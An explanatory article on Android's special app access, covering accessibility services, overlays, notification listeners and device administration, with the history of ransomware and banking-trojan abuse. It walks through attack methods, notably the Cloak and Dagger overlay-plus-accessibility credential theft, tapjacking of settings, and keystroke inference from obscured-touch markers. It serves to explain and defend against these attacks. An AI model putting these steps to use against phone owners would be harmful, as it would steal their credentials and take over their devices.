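# Special app access on Android: accessibility services, device administration, notification access and drawing over other apps

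## How Android confines apps and why some powers are switched on in settings

Android, Google's operating system for phones, tablets and other devices, normally keeps apps apart, so that one app can't see what another displays or press its buttons. But a screen reader for a blind user must read every app aloud, and a company's email app may have to wipe a stolen phone. For such cases Android has special app access, a set of powers that an app gets only after the user turns them on in system settings.

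Four of these powers matter most for security. An accessibility service can read other apps' screens and act on them. An app that may draw over other apps can put its own windows, called overlays, on top of theirs. A notification listener receives the notifications that other apps post. A device administrator can enforce rules such as a minimum password length, and can lock or wipe the phone. (Accessibility services have a settings menu of their own, but the user grants them in much the same way, and in its broad sense the term covers them too.)

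Banking trojans, which pose as useful apps to steal from people's accounts, have also relied on these powers for years. AI systems that operate a phone for its owner have recently begun to use some of them too.

### The sandbox

On a traditional desktop computer, a program runs with the full authority of whoever is logged in. *The Android Platform Security Model* (2019), by Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and others working on Android at Google, points out that ransomware can encrypt the user's files without bypassing any security controls, because the user's account is allowed to rewrite them. Android, the paper explains, does not treat an app as a fully authorised agent of the person who installed it.

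Android keeps apps separate by using the user IDs built into the Linux kernel, the innermost part of the operating system. On a shared computer, Linux gives each person a numeric user ID and keeps their files and programs separate. Android instead gives each app its own ID and runs it in its own process. This arrangement is the app's sandbox. In an example from the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, the kernel stops app A from reading app B's data, or from dialing the phone without permission, because app A's ID lacks the necessary privileges. The same limits apply whatever language the app is written in.

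An app has to request anything outside its sandbox from a system service. For example, when an app requests the phone's location, the location service checks whether that app's ID has the location permission before providing it. The service has to make this check because Android doesn't rely on any app's code to enforce the app's own limits.

Mayrhofer and colleagues describe the principle behind this as multi-party consent, in which an action goes ahead only if the user, the platform and the developer all agree to it. An app controls its own private data, and the user can't simply hand that data to another app. This restricts the user, but it also prevents anyone from tricking the user into handing the data over.

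Special app access loosens this protection. The threats that Mayrhofer and colleagues expect from untrusted apps include imitating another app's screens, reading their content, and injecting taps or keystrokes into them. Accessibility services are designed to read and operate other apps' screens, and overlays make imitation much easier. Android requires the user's consent for either one, but not the consent of the company whose app is on the screen, such as a bank.

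### Three kinds of permission

Every app comes with a manifest, a file that describes the app to the system and lists the permissions it may need. Android handles each permission according to its kind, and Google's *Permissions on Android* lists three main kinds.

- **Install-time permissions** carry little risk, and the system grants them automatically when the user installs the app. Internet access is one.
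- **Runtime permissions** protect more sensitive things, such as the camera. The app requests them while it runs, and the system shows a pop-up dialog in which the user allows or denies the request.
- **Special permissions** protect particularly powerful actions, such as drawing over other apps. Only Android itself and device manufacturers can define them. An app cannot bring up a dialog for them, so the user has to go to settings.

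Mayrhofer and colleagues rank special access above runtime permissions in severity and write that it has "much higher granting friction". They describe two classes above it, one for preinstalled apps and one for software signed with the same key as the component that defines the permission. Users generally cannot grant either of those, so special access is about the most that a user can give a downloaded app.

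The division dates largely from Android 6.0, released in 2015. Before then, users accepted sensitive permissions as a list when they installed an app. Android 6.0 moved permissions such as location and camera into pop-up dialogs shown at the moment of use. Android Authority reported that Hiroshi Lockheimer of Google hoped the new system would break people's "finger memory", his term for most people's habit of tapping Accept without going through the list.

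Drawing over other apps had also been on the installation list, but Android 6.0 turned it into a switch that the user has to find in settings, according to CommonsWare's *SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW, Android O, and Disappointment* (2017), an account for Android developers. But from version 6.0.1, CommonsWare adds, apps that requested the permission began to get it automatically.

### A settings grant, step by step

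A messaging app might show floating chat bubbles over whatever else is on the screen, as Facebook's "chat heads" did. For such an app, Google's *Request special permissions* recommends that developers follow roughly this sequence.

1. The developer declares the permission in the manifest. This grants nothing, but it puts the app on the "Special app access" page in settings.
2. The user does something that needs the power, such as turning on chat bubbles. The app checks whether it already has the permission.
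3. If it doesn't, the app shows a screen of its own. This explains what the app wants to do and why, gives brief instructions for finding the switch, and offers a way to decline.
4. The app opens the relevant settings page, which pauses the app. For overlays, since Android 11, this is a general list of apps, and the user has to pick out the right one.
5. The user reads whatever the system displays about the power, and turns the switch on or leaves it off.
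6. When the user comes back, the app checks the result. If the answer was no, it should carry on without the feature. It should also check again each time it needs the power.

Although much of this is advice, Android enforces the declaration and the switch. The developer writes the explanation in step 3, so a dishonest developer can write anything there.

In step 5, the user sees different text depending on the power. Android shows a warning when the user turns on an accessibility service. For a device administrator, it lists the policies that the app has declared, according to Google's *Enhancing security with device management policies*.

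Device administration also departs from the usual pattern in a way that favours the app. The app can open the system's activation screen directly and add its own text explaining the request, as sample code in Google's device administration guide does. The user still has to agree, but the result looks rather like a dialog that the app triggers and that includes some of the app's own persuasion.

### Two designs behind the switches

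The switches look alike to the user, but drawing over other apps works differently from the other three.

Drawing over other apps is a permission that the app itself holds. Android stores the user's choice as a setting for that app and checks it when the app tries to put a window over another app. If the user has turned the setting off, the system refuses. If the user has never changed it, the system checks whether the app has the permission by some other route, which an ordinary app usually doesn't. Android 11, however, automatically grants the permission to apps with the call-screening role. It also grants it to apps that are recording the screen, unless the user has explicitly refused. The recording grant is mainly for people who livestream games, and it ends when the recording stops.

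An app that provides an accessibility service, notification listener or device administrator never holds the key permission itself. The developer writes a component, a part of the app that the system can call on its own, and declares in the manifest that anything connecting to it must hold a certain permission. For accessibility services, this permission is BIND_ACCESSIBILITY_SERVICE, which only the system holds.

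The BIND_ACCESSIBILITY_SERVICE line in a screen reader's manifest restricts who may call the screen reader, though it looks like a request for a power. *Android permissions for system developers* states that the permission goes to the system and not to the app that contains the service. The document is a copy of notes from the Android source code, kept by AICP, a custom version of Android.

According to Google's *AccessibilityService* reference page for developers, an accessibility service starts only when the user turns it on in device settings. The system then binds to the service, notifies it of the connection, and begins sending it events, such as a button click. The service runs until the user turns it off or it disables itself. If the developer has left the binding requirement out of the manifest, the system ignores the service.

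A notification listener follows the same pattern. Google's *NotificationListenerService* tells developers that the listener should wait for the system's signal that it has connected before it performs any operation. A device administrator receives broadcasts of particular events instead of keeping a connection open. For example, if the user picks a new password that is too short for the company's rules, the system notifies the administrator component, and the app can then prompt for a longer one.

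The binding requirement keeps a third app from posing as the system and misusing another developer's screen reader or administrator component. It doesn't protect the user from the developer who wrote the component. A criminal developer's component will also meet the requirement, and the main obstacle left on the phone itself is then the user's decision whether to turn on the switch.

### Why a settings screen, and where it fails

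Android puts these powers in settings rather than in a pop-up dialog partly because of prompt fatigue. Mayrhofer and colleagues warn that people who face yes-or-no questions all day stop reading them. A dialog asking to let an app read every screen on the phone would look much like a routine request to use the camera. Using a settings page takes some effort, and the page has room for a warning specific to the power being granted.

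An app also chooses when to show a runtime permission dialog, which includes an Allow button. That is acceptable because, according to the notes that AICP reproduces, these dialogs are supposed to confirm something the user has just asked for. For example, someone who presses a "show me the next ATM" button expects a request for location. The special permissions are for a very small number of apps, and the notes describe granting them as "intentionally very heavy weight", so that the user really has to understand the use. An app can still choose when to send someone to settings, but it can't bring up an Allow button itself.

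Google has changed its mind about how much effort it should take to let an app draw over others. An early version of the overlay request took users to a general list. The Android engineer Billy Lau then changed it so that an app could send users straight to its own switch (Lau, in *Intents to 'draw over other apps' should go direct to the package's*, page). Android 11 removed this shortcut. Rufino, in *Ignore "package:&lt;package&gt;" in MANAGE_OVERLAY_PERMISSION intent*, explained that the direct route made it too easy for malicious apps to fool people into enabling the permission, and that Google knew of malware that tried to do so. Going through the list would add some friction, "which hopefully will allow more time for consideration".

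The friction is small, as the title of Android Police's *Granting overlay permissions in Android 11 takes one more tap* (2020) indicates. The extra tap may well stop a person who would have flipped the only switch in sight without thinking. But Rufino expressed a hope and gave no measurements, and it is hard to see why the tap would stop someone who knows which app to look for and has already decided to grant the permission.

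The weakness of this approach is that extra steps in settings protect users who aren't paying attention, but a user who is being coached through those steps is paying close attention. Honest apps routinely coach users this way, since Google's guide tells developers to include instructions. For example, the security company Trend Micro has a help page for customers who have seen Android's warning about its app's request for accessibility access. There the company explains what to do and why the permission is safe, and acknowledges that the warning "can sound alarming". This advice may be sound for Trend Micro's app, but a fake security app could display the same text, and a user who has learned from a real app that the warning is nothing to worry about is less likely to heed it the next time.

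Google Play's rules offer some protection, but they don't apply to apps from elsewhere. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* requires Play apps that use accessibility for purposes other than helping people with disabilities to disclose the use prominently and get consent.

Android also can't rely on users to notice a mistake afterwards. The permission settings exist partly so that users can revisit earlier choices, but according to the notes that AICP reproduces, few do. Android 11 added a one-time option for location, the microphone and the camera, which limits the damage from a careless tap. Google's description of how accessibility services start and stop includes no such option, so a service that a user turned on for a scammer can stay on for months.

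Mayrhofer and colleagues hold that an operating system must not push a difficult problem onto its user. Special app access seems to do this, because whether an app should be able to read every screen depends mostly on whether its developer is honest, and a settings page cannot show that. They acknowledge that apps abused the accessibility interfaces despite the consent requirement, and that Android tightened them as a result.

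Removing these powers would break apps that disabled people depend on. Reserving them for apps that Google has vetted would conflict with another of Android's basic rules, that developers can distribute apps without central approval. Android 13 introduced a partial restriction by blocking some of these switches for apps installed from outside a store.

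## 2010 to 2015: what the four powers let an app do

Android added the four powers one at a time and for unrelated reasons. Apps could ask to draw over other apps from the first release in 2008. Accessibility services followed with Android 1.6 in 2009, device administration with Android 2.2 in 2010, and notification listeners with Android 4.3 in 2013. By the end of 2015, criminals were using device administration to lock people out of their phones, and the other three powers provided most of what banking trojans would later need.

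### Accessibility services

Google's *Create an accessibility service* gives screen readers, voice control and Switch Access as examples of what the power is for. (Switch Access lets people operate a phone with physical buttons instead of the touchscreen.)

Accessibility services gained abilities over several Android versions, according to Google's developer reference. From the beginning, a service could receive events, such as a button click. Android 4.1, in 2012, let it read the active window from the top down and press the back and home buttons. Android 4.3 let it receive key presses, for example from a physical keyboard, before the rest of the system did, and stop them from reaching the app. Android 5.0, in 2014, gave it a list of all the windows on the screen that a sighted user could interact with.

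Each service's developer decides how much of this it uses. In a configuration file, the developer sets which types of event the service receives, whether it covers all apps or only some, and whether it reads the contents of windows. The developer can also change some of these settings, including the types of event, while the service is running. The user can only turn the whole service on or off.

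Suppose someone who uses a voice-control service taps "Checkout" in a shopping app, and then asks the service to press the next button.

1. The tap changes the state of the shopping app's screen, and Android produces an event that records a click.
2. The system sends the event to every running service whose configuration includes this type of event and this app. A service can ask for a minimum interval between events, so that a busy screen doesn't flood it.
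3. The event carries the name of the shopping app, an identifier for the button, and the button's text. Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, in *Cloak and Dagger*, a 2017 paper on attacks that use accessibility services and overlays, point out that this is enough to reconstruct the context in which the event occurred.
4. The service asks for the source of the event. It gets a node, which is the entry for the "Checkout" button in the accessibility tree. The tree describes the screen as a hierarchy of elements such as lists, buttons and pieces of text.
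5. From there the service can move to any other node, whether or not that element had anything to do with the event. It looks for one with the text "Place order" and checks that the element is clickable.
6. The service performs a click on that node, and the shopping app places the order. If the user had said "go back" instead, the service would have triggered the back button, which works whatever app is in front.
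7. The shopping app shows a confirmation screen. This produces new events, and the service can start again from step 2.

The service needs nothing from the shopping app except an ordinary button with a label, and it doesn't need the button's position on the screen. The main practical difficulty is timing. Google warns that a node can hold outdated information because a window may change at any moment.

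Some apps don't respond properly to a click on a node, so since Android 7.0 (2016) a service can send a tap or swipe to the touchscreen itself, and Android treats it as if a person had made it. This cancels any gesture already in progress, including the user's own. Android 11 let services take screenshots, and Android 13 let them enter text as a keyboard app does. On its reference page, Google now suggests using the screenshots for "machine learning-based visual screen understanding", although it opens the page by telling developers to use accessibility services only to help people with disabilities.

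Android withholds some content from accessibility services. According to Fratantonio and colleagues, it removes the text of fields that it can identify as password fields, so a service can find the password box on a login page but should not be able to read its contents. Since Android 14, the system also has a specific error for a failed screenshot of a window with secure content. The password rule doesn't cover a bank balance, a private message or a one-time code, which are ordinary text once an app displays them. A screen reader would be of little use if it couldn't read such text.

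Among 4,455 top apps on Google Play, Fratantonio and colleagues found only 24 with an accessibility service, and none of the 24 was purely for people with disabilities. Disabled people may still have been using accessibility services, since a good screen reader can be indispensable to its users without being among the most popular apps. Most of the 24 were security apps such as password managers, app lockers (which put a code in front of other apps) and antivirus programs. So by 2017 Google could not restrict accessibility services to their stated purpose without breaking apps that many millions of people had installed.

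### Drawing over other apps

Overlays include chat bubbles and the floating controls of some music players. Android's documentation warned that "very few apps should use this permission", but Fratantonio and colleagues found that about 10% of the same 4,455 top apps (454) requested it.

The permission lets an app control part of what the user sees and influence where the user's touches go, but it doesn't let the app read anything in the app underneath. The developer sets this behavior with flags, which are options attached to the window. Fratantonio and colleagues single out three of them.

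- **FLAG_NOT_FOCUSABLE** stops the overlay from receiving key presses, which go to the window behind it. Setting this flag also sets FLAG_NOT_TOUCH_MODAL.
- **FLAG_NOT_TOUCH_MODAL** lets touches outside the overlay's edges reach the window behind. Without it, the overlay takes every touch on the screen, wherever it lands.
- **FLAG_WATCH_OUTSIDE_TOUCH** notifies the overlay's app when someone touches the screen outside the overlay.

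A chat bubble with none of these flags would make the phone unusable, because it would take every key press and every touch, even those outside the bubble. With FLAG_NOT_FOCUSABLE set, the person can type and tap as usual, and only touches on the bubble go to the messaging app.

A developer can have an overlay catch the touches that land on it or let them pass through, but Android doesn't allow both for the same touch. If the overlay catches a touch, its app receives the exact location, and the app below never receives the touch. If the touch passes through, the app below may receive it, but the overlay's app isn't notified.

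Without this rule, an app could lay an invisible overlay over each key of the on-screen keyboard, note which one the person touched, and pass the touch to the real key. The text would appear as normal, and the app would have a record of everything typed, including passwords.

FLAG_WATCH_OUTSIDE_TOUCH could have let an app get around the rule by putting a tiny overlay in a corner and tracking touches everywhere else. To prevent this, Android reports the position of a touch in another app as (0,0), so the overlay's app learns that a touch happened but not where. This also makes it hard to trick someone into a series of taps, because the app can't easily tell whether the last tap hit its target and it should show the next picture.

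An app can still deceive people under this rule. An overlay that catches touches can imitate a bank's login page and collect what the person enters, while one that lets touches through can cover a real button with a false label, so that the person agrees to something without knowing it. An app that also runs an accessibility service has another way to find out what the person did, which makes the two powers much more dangerous together.

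Android 6.0 introduced a switch for overlays, which Google says is now under Settings > Apps > Special app access. Fratantonio and colleagues found that the automatic grants CommonsWare noticed went to apps installed through the Play Store. Apps built for Android 6.0 or later no longer showed the old permission list at installation, so a person could install such an app and never learn that it could draw over others. The researchers believe Google made these grants automatic deliberately, because apps with hundreds of millions of users requested the permission and a prompt would have interfered with using them.

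### Notification listeners

Notification listeners suit smartwatch apps, which have to copy notifications from the phone to the watch, and replacements for Android's notification panel, which have to list and clear them.

When any app posts a notification, Android passes the listener an object that, according to Google, contains the original notification, the tag and number that identify it, and the name of the app that posted it. The listener therefore gets the notification's title and text, and the action Android would carry out if the user tapped it. When the listener first connects, it can retrieve all outstanding notifications. Android also calls the listener when a notification is removed and, since Android 8.0, gives the reason, such as the user clicking on it.

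The listener can read many one-time codes because they arrive as text messages. The bank sends a code, the messaging app posts a notification containing the message text, and the listener receives a copy. The listener doesn't need permission to read text messages, and the user doesn't need to open the messaging app. The original design did not distinguish codes from other notification text. A code that an authenticator app displays only on its own screen would not reach the listener, although an accessibility service might read it there.

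A listener can also dismiss one notification or all of them, so the phone's owner may not notice that a code has arrived. The message would still be in the messaging app. Banking trojans later used notification access to steal codes.

A notification listener can do less than an accessibility service. It can read only what apps put in notifications, and it can't move around inside another app. Since Android 12, the user has also been able to restrict a listener to certain types of notification, such as conversations. If neither the developer nor the user sets a restriction, the listener receives every type.

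The user can turn a listener off under Notification Access in settings. Google's *Notification access and notification listener policy* states that this works even if the phone's manufacturer enabled the listener by default. Turning a listener off doesn't recover anything it has already received. Lockdown mode, which disables fingerprint unlocking and hides notifications on the lock screen, has the same problem. Since Android 14, entering this mode cancels notifications, and Google tells developers on its reference page that their listeners must delete their own copies as well. Android has no obvious way to enforce this, so deletion presumably depends on the developer's honesty.

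### Device administration

Google introduced device administration in 2010, when employees were starting to read company email on their phones. Google's *Device administration overview* gives the example of Android's own Email app, which let the administrators of a Microsoft Exchange mail server require a password on every phone that connected and erase lost phones.

An administrator app uses policies that its developer must list in a file inside the app. Most of them concern the screen lock and set the password's minimum length, how many letters, digits or symbols it must contain, when it expires, and whether the user can reuse an old one. The app can also set how many wrong attempts it takes for the phone to erase itself, and how long the phone can be inactive, from 1 to 60 minutes, before it locks. Android 3.0 added a policy that requires encrypted storage, and Android 4.0 added one that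 disables the camera. The app can also lock the phone immediately or restore it to factory settings. If several administrators are active, the strictest rule applies.

None of these policies lets the app read messages or see other apps' screens. Device administration is therefore a poor tool for spying on a phone's owner, though a much better one for locking the owner out.

The activation screen lists these policies. It also shows a brief message about the risk, as Zheng, Dellarocca and colleagues note in *GreatEatlon*, a paper on detecting mobile ransomware. If the user declines, the app stays on the phone but can't enforce anything.

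The user can't uninstall an active administrator app without first deactivating it in settings. In 2014 this was done under Settings > Security > Device Administrators, and Softpedia's *Crypto-malware starts to evolve and seeks English-speaking victims* said that not many users knew about it. On more recent phones the option is under Settings > Security and privacy > Device admin apps, according to AirDroid's *Guide to Device Admin Android*. The extra step helps companies prevent accidental removal of their rules, but it also makes malware harder to remove.

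### Ransomware as administrator, 2014 and 2015

Ransomware on a phone either encrypts the owner's files or locks the screen, and then demands money. In July 2014 a new version of Simplocker, the first Android ransomware known to encrypt files, began asking to become a device administrator. It posed as a Flash video player. ESET's *Malware that encrypts Android phones using FBI child-abuse warnings to scare victims* (2014) describes a ransom note for $300, supposedly from the FBI.

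Robert Lipovsky of the security company ESET said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Enhanced English-speaking Simplocker Spotted in the Wild* that Simplocker requested device administrator status only to protect itself, because the user had to revoke the status before uninstalling it. "And that's rather difficult to do when the ransomware is locking ...", he added. Simplocker didn't use any of the administrator's policies against its victims.

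Lockerpin, which ESET reported in September 2015, changed the phone's PIN. ESET's *Aggressive Android ransomware spreading fast* (2015) calls it the first known Android screen locker in the wild to do so. Earlier screen lockers had only kept a ransom window in front of everything else by reopening it in an endless loop. Victims could often start the phone in Safe Mode, in which downloaded apps don't run, and then deactivate and uninstall the malware.

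The Lockerpin malware spread outside Google Play as an app called "Porn Droid". Once installed, it opened the activation screen for device administrators and covered it with a window about an "Update patch installation", so victims who clicked through the supposed update made Lockerpin an administrator. It then set a new PIN and demanded $500 from victims for allegedly viewing forbidden pornography. If a victim tried to deactivate the administrator, Lockerpin put another false window over the screen, and pressing Continue there reactivated it. It also tried to shut down three antivirus apps.

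Victims could remove Lockerpin in Safe Mode, but this didn't remove the PIN it had set. The malware had generated the PIN at random and had not sent it to the attacker, so according to ESET even the attacker couldn't unlock the phone. Owners could get back in only with a factory reset, which erased everything on the phone, unless they already had full control over the operating system or had management software that could reset the PIN.

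Simplocker's victims saw the real activation screen and agreed to it, presumably because they believed they were installing a video player. Lockerpin covered the activation screen with another window, so its victims couldn't see what they were agreeing to. A clearer warning on that screen might have helped some of Simplocker's victims, but it couldn't have helped Lockerpin's.

Banking trojans also used device administration. In *Pocket Sized Badness*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Maggi (2016) described Svpeng, which had stolen about $1 million through banking fraud before its makers added file encryption and a screen lock that relied on administrator powers.

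These attacks reached a fairly small share of phones. According to figures that Zheng and colleagues cite, mobile ransomware of all kinds infected nearly 100,000 people in 2015, when some 1.9 billion people used smartphones and tablets. But the number infected was five times that of 2014, and a victim of Lockerpin could lose every photo on the phone.

Because Android required administrators to declare their policies, defenders could check apps for dangerous ones. Zheng and colleagues built a detector that an app store could run on each app. It looks for an administrator component, and then for dangerous policies such as changing the unlock password or wiping the phone. If it finds both, it checks whether the app's code can reach the commands that do these things. A legitimate anti-theft app might well match this description, so the detector also looks for threatening text and for code that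 encrypts the user's files.

### How Google cut device administration back

Google first responded in Android 7.0 ("Nougat") by removing the commands that ransomware used. By then a family called Lockdroid was also changing people's screen-lock passwords. Symantec's *Android Nougat prevents ransomware resetting device passwords* explains that an administrator app could still set a password on a phone that had none, but could no longer replace an existing one. Android often exempts older apps from changes, but it applied this limit to them too, so malware authors couldn't avoid it by building for an earlier version.

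Google (2016) also stopped notifying administrator apps that the user was about to deactivate them. Until then, a call from the system had let the app display a warning, for example that the user would lose access to company email. Lockerpin had responded to removal attempts with its false window, probably using this call.

The change did not protect people whose phones never received Android 7.0, or those who had never set a PIN. Android 11 closed the second gap in 2020, when the policy for resetting passwords stopped working for ordinary administrators, according to Google's *Device admin deprecation*.

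Meanwhile, Google was moving companies off device administration for a different reason. Companies wanted more control than it offered, such as a way to stop employees from removing the administrator. But any app could become an administrator if the user agreed, so it was unsafe to give administrators that much power. Android 5.0 had introduced two alternatives in 2014.

- A **managed device** is one that the company controls as a whole, normally because the company owns it. Switching an existing phone from device administration to this mode requires a factory reset, so a malicious app can't take over a phone in everyday use by getting its owner to press Activate.
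- A **work profile** is a separate container for work apps and their data on an employee's own phone. The company can erase the container without touching the employee's photos. An app can set up a work profile on a phone that is already in use, and criminals later took advantage of this by cloning banking apps into one.

In Android 9, released in 2018, Google marked four of the old policies as deprecated, meaning that they still worked but developers should stop relying on them. Samsung's *Knox SDK frequently asked questions* lists them as disabling the camera, disabling lock-screen features, making passwords expire, and setting rules for passwords. In Android 10, a year later, they stopped working for apps built for that version. Apps built for older versions kept them, but Google required app updates to target Android 10 by November 2020. Google could make this change more gently than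 the one in Android 7.0 because ransomware has little use for password rules.

Device administrator apps can still lock and wipe a phone. Google's *Why it’s time for enterprises to adopt Android’s modern device management APIs* explains that apps such as Find My Device, which people use to lock or erase a lost phone, depend on these functions. A malicious app can therefore still do both if the user activates it as an administrator.

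Google could reduce device administration this far because most of its legitimate users could do without the features it removed. Companies got better tools, and owners of lost phones kept the two commands they needed, but accessibility services have no such replacement.

### The four powers compared

The table shows the powers as they stood at the end of 2015, with the menu names of more recent versions.

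| | Accessibility service | Drawing over other apps | Notification listener | Device administrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First version | Android 1.6 (2009) | Android 1.0 (2008) | Android 4.3 (2013) | Android 2.2 (2010) |
| Intended use | Screen readers, voice control, Switch Access | Floating controls and system-level messages | Smartwatches, replacement notification panels | Company email, remote lock and wipe |
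| What the app can read | Events and window contents in other apps | Touches on its own overlays, and the fact that a touch happened elsewhere | Every app's notifications, including their text | Nothing inside other apps |
| What the app can do | Click, scroll, go back or home, swallow key presses | Cover or imitate other apps, catch touches | Dismiss notifications, trigger the action behind them | Set password rules, change the screen-lock password, disable the camera, lock or wipe the phone |
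| Main limit | No text from password fields | Can't catch a touch and also pass it on | Sees only what apps put in notifications | Works only through the policies it has declared |
| Where the user turns it on or off | Settings > Accessibility | Settings > Apps > Special app access | Notification Access, in settings | Settings > Security and privacy > Device admin apps; the user must deactivate it before uninstalling |

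## From 2015: attacks that draw over other apps

An app that can draw over other apps can deceive people in two basic ways. It can put a fake login screen over a real app and record what the person types, as many banking trojans later did. It can also hide a real button behind a harmless picture so that the person presses it without knowing, which is called clickjacking. Lockerpin used clickjacking in 2015 to become a device administrator. In 2017, researchers showed that an app which also ran an accessibility service could carry out either attack with hardly any sign that something was wrong.

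### What an overlay can't do alone

Malware that imitates a bank's login page has to show the copy when the bank's app is in front, because a login page that appears in the middle of a game would alert almost anyone. But the overlay permission doesn't reveal which app is in front. Earlier attacks worked this out from information that Android leaked, for example through files in which Linux lists details of running programs. Fratantonio and colleagues note that Google was systematically closing these leaks. The malware may also raise suspicion after it gets the password, because when it removes the copy, the real app is still on its login page and the person has to log in again.

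Clickjacking, usually called tapjacking on phones, requires the false label to line up with the real button, so the attacker must adapt the attack to the shape of the phone's screen (Lim, 2015, *Android Tapjacking Vulnerability*). Many settings also take several taps to change, and because Android hides the position of each tap, the attacker can't easily tell when to show the next label.

An accessibility service has the opposite weakness. It can detect which app is open and press that app's buttons, but the user can see it happening. Fratantonio and colleagues mention adware that used an accessibility service to install other apps. Victims could see this and would probably try to uninstall the adware or reset the phone.

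### Cloak and Dagger

Fratantonio and colleagues identify four "primitives", or basic abilities, that an attacker needs for complete control over what a person sees and enters.

- **Changing what the user sees.** An overlay can cover all or part of the screen with anything the attacker likes.
- **Knowing what is on the screen.** Accessibility events identify the app in front and the page it is showing.
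- **Entering input for the user.** An accessibility service can press buttons and fill in text fields.
- **Knowing what the user enters, and when.** The service receives an event when the person presses something, so the app can update the false picture to match.

People usually notice an attack because the phone doesn't respond as they expect, but an app with both kinds of access can make it appear to respond normally. The researchers demonstrated this with the Facebook app's login page.

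1. The malicious app's accessibility service receives an event showing that the person has opened Facebook's login page.
2. The app draws copies of the password field and the login button exactly over the real ones.
3. The person types the password into the copy and presses the false button.
4. The service enters the same password in the real field and presses the real button.
5. The app removes its overlays. The person is now logged in, as expected, and the app can check that the password was correct.

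The same method would work against a bank's app. Since the malware contains none of the real app's code, it would also escape detectors that look for altered copies of well-known apps.

Some attacks needed only the accessibility service. Android withheld the text of password fields but treated the on-screen keyboard as an ordinary app, so a service could get an event for each key the person pressed. The number pad on the lock screen had the same flaw, so a service could record the PIN, enter it later and operate other apps while the screen stayed off. It couldn't unlock a phone that used a pattern, because accessibility services couldn't swipe on Android 6.0.1, the version the researchers tested.

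### How overlays lured users into enabling accessibility

An attacker still had to get both the overlay permission and accessibility access. Android granted the overlay permission automatically to apps from the Play Store. The combination was also fairly common. Of the 24 top apps that Fratantonio and colleagues found using an accessibility service, 17 also requested the overlay permission, and several of those had more than a hundred million users.

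The researchers also submitted their own app to the Play Store. It requested both powers and contained undisguised code for downloading and running other programs. Google approved it after a few hours.

Accessibility access was harder to get because the user had to turn it on in settings. This meant tapping the app's name in a list, then the switch, then the OK button on a warning. The malicious app opened the settings page and covered it with a fake tutorial, whose "Start Tutorial", "Next" and "OK" buttons sat where the user needed to tap.

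To follow the person's progress, the app built the tutorial from several overlays with a small hole between them. The overlays caught any touch that landed on them and reported its position. A touch in the hole went through to the settings page, and Android concealed its position by reporting it as (0,0), as it does for any touch in another app. Since the hole was the only way through, (0,0) meant that the person had pressed the right spot, and the app could move on to the next page. The three taps didn't have to come one after another, so an attacker could spread them through a game.

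Once the service was running, the app played a short video. While the video covered the screen, the service allowed sideloading, installed a second app, turned on all its permissions and made it a device administrator. The first app could then install the genuine app it had been imitating and delete itself.

### The check for obscured touches

Google had already tried to stop this kind of clickjacking. In 2016, a security researcher had shown that an overlay could cover the OK button on the accessibility warning. In response, Google added a marker, FLAG_WINDOW_IS_OBSCURED, to the information that a button receives about each touch. Android sets the marker if the touch passed through another app's overlay, and the button can then ignore the touch. The Settings app ignored such touches and displayed a message that it "can't verify your response" because another app was obscuring the request.

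The check failed in several ways. For example, it considered only the point the person touched, so an overlay could cover the rest of the button. According to Fratantonio and colleagues, Google saw no practical risk in this and had no plans to fix it.

They argue that the check would be inadequate even if Android made sure the whole button was visible, because an OK button doesn't show what the person is agreeing to. If an overlay leaves the button clear but hides the warning around it, the person may think they are dismissing a message in a game.

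Android also didn't set the marker when the press came from an accessibility service, so the researchers' app could turn on protected switches behind a full-screen video. The button for activating a device administrator had no such protection.

The marker even made a new attack possible, in which an app with only the overlay permission could record everything the person typed. The app placed an invisible overlay on each key of the on-screen keyboard, stacking the overlays in a known order. All the overlays let touches through, and Android notified each one that a touch had happened, but not where. The notification included the marker if the touch had gone through an overlay higher in the stack. If the person pressed the key under the fifth overlay from the bottom, only the four below it received the marker, and because each key produced a different pattern, the app could tell which one had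 been pressed.

Android's source code contained a second marker to show that another window partly covered the one being touched, even if the touch landed on a clear area. The public documentation wrongly attributed this behavior to the original marker. In *Cloak & Dagger*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues (2017) showed a programmer's comment beside the second marker: "Unlike FLAG_WINDOW_IS_OBSCURED, this is actually true."

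Many overlays are harmless, and a stricter check can cause problems for people who use them. The talk's example is Twilight, an app that tints the screen. On Android 6.0, a bug prevented people from granting permissions to any app while Twilight was on.

### Would anyone notice?

Fratantonio and colleagues supplied a phone and tried the attacks on 20 people at their research institution. They told the participants that the study was checking whether a new security mechanism had noticeable effects. Each person went through the tutorial and logged in to Facebook with a test account. They did each task twice, once with the attack and once without, in random order.

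None of the 20 suspected an attack. In the Facebook test, 18 noticed no difference between the runs. The other two saw graphical glitches from bugs in the prototype but didn't realize what the glitches meant. After the researchers explained the attack to them, these two tried again and still couldn't tell which run was which.

At the end, the researchers told everyone that the app was malicious and let them explore the phone, but nobody worked out what had happened. One person found the second app in the list of device administrators, where it appeared as "Google Parental Control", and thought it was part of the system. Only two of the 20 knew what the overlay permission did, only five could describe accessibility services, and nobody knew about both.

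The participants were a small group from one institution, and people may be less likely to notice something odd on a borrowed phone than on their own. But the participants were looking for differences and had a clean run to compare with, which a real victim wouldn't have. The study is good evidence that the attacks were hard to see, but it doesn't show how many people would install such an app.

### The researchers' proposed defence

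Another defence would be to show people which app they are really using, or warn them about an overlay. *Using Hover to Compromise the Confidentiality of User Input on Android* (2016), a paper on a related overlay attack, casts doubt on whether such indicators work. It cites a large user study in which 42% of people carried on as normal, even though they knew an attack was possible and the indicator was there.

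Fratantonio and colleagues instead wanted Android to enforce the protection. A developer would mark a button, a text field or a whole app as security-sensitive, and Android would apply four rules.

- No other app's overlay appears while the person is using an app that is showing a sensitive element.
- The element accepts no touch if something covered the screen in the past few seconds, so that the person has time to read what is there.
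- Accessibility services can't press it, although they can still fill in text, as password managers do.
- Accessibility services can't read it and receive no events about it, since even knowing which key someone pressed may reveal a password.

The developer would only have to set a flag, whereas with the existing check each developer had to decide how to handle a suspicious touch.

The rules would have broken some useful features, such as the overlay in which the LastPass password manager offered to fill in a login form. For these, the researchers proposed popups that the system would draw in a fixed style, naming the app responsible and dimming the background. An app could choose the popup's words and buttons but couldn't imitate anything else on the screen.

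The harder problem is that some disabled people need an accessibility service to press these buttons. The researchers suggest giving full access only to services that carry the system's own signature. That would protect most users, but someone who relies on an independent developer's screen reader or switch control might be unable to confirm a payment. The researchers acknowledge that the defence also depends on developers marking the right elements.

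### How Google responded

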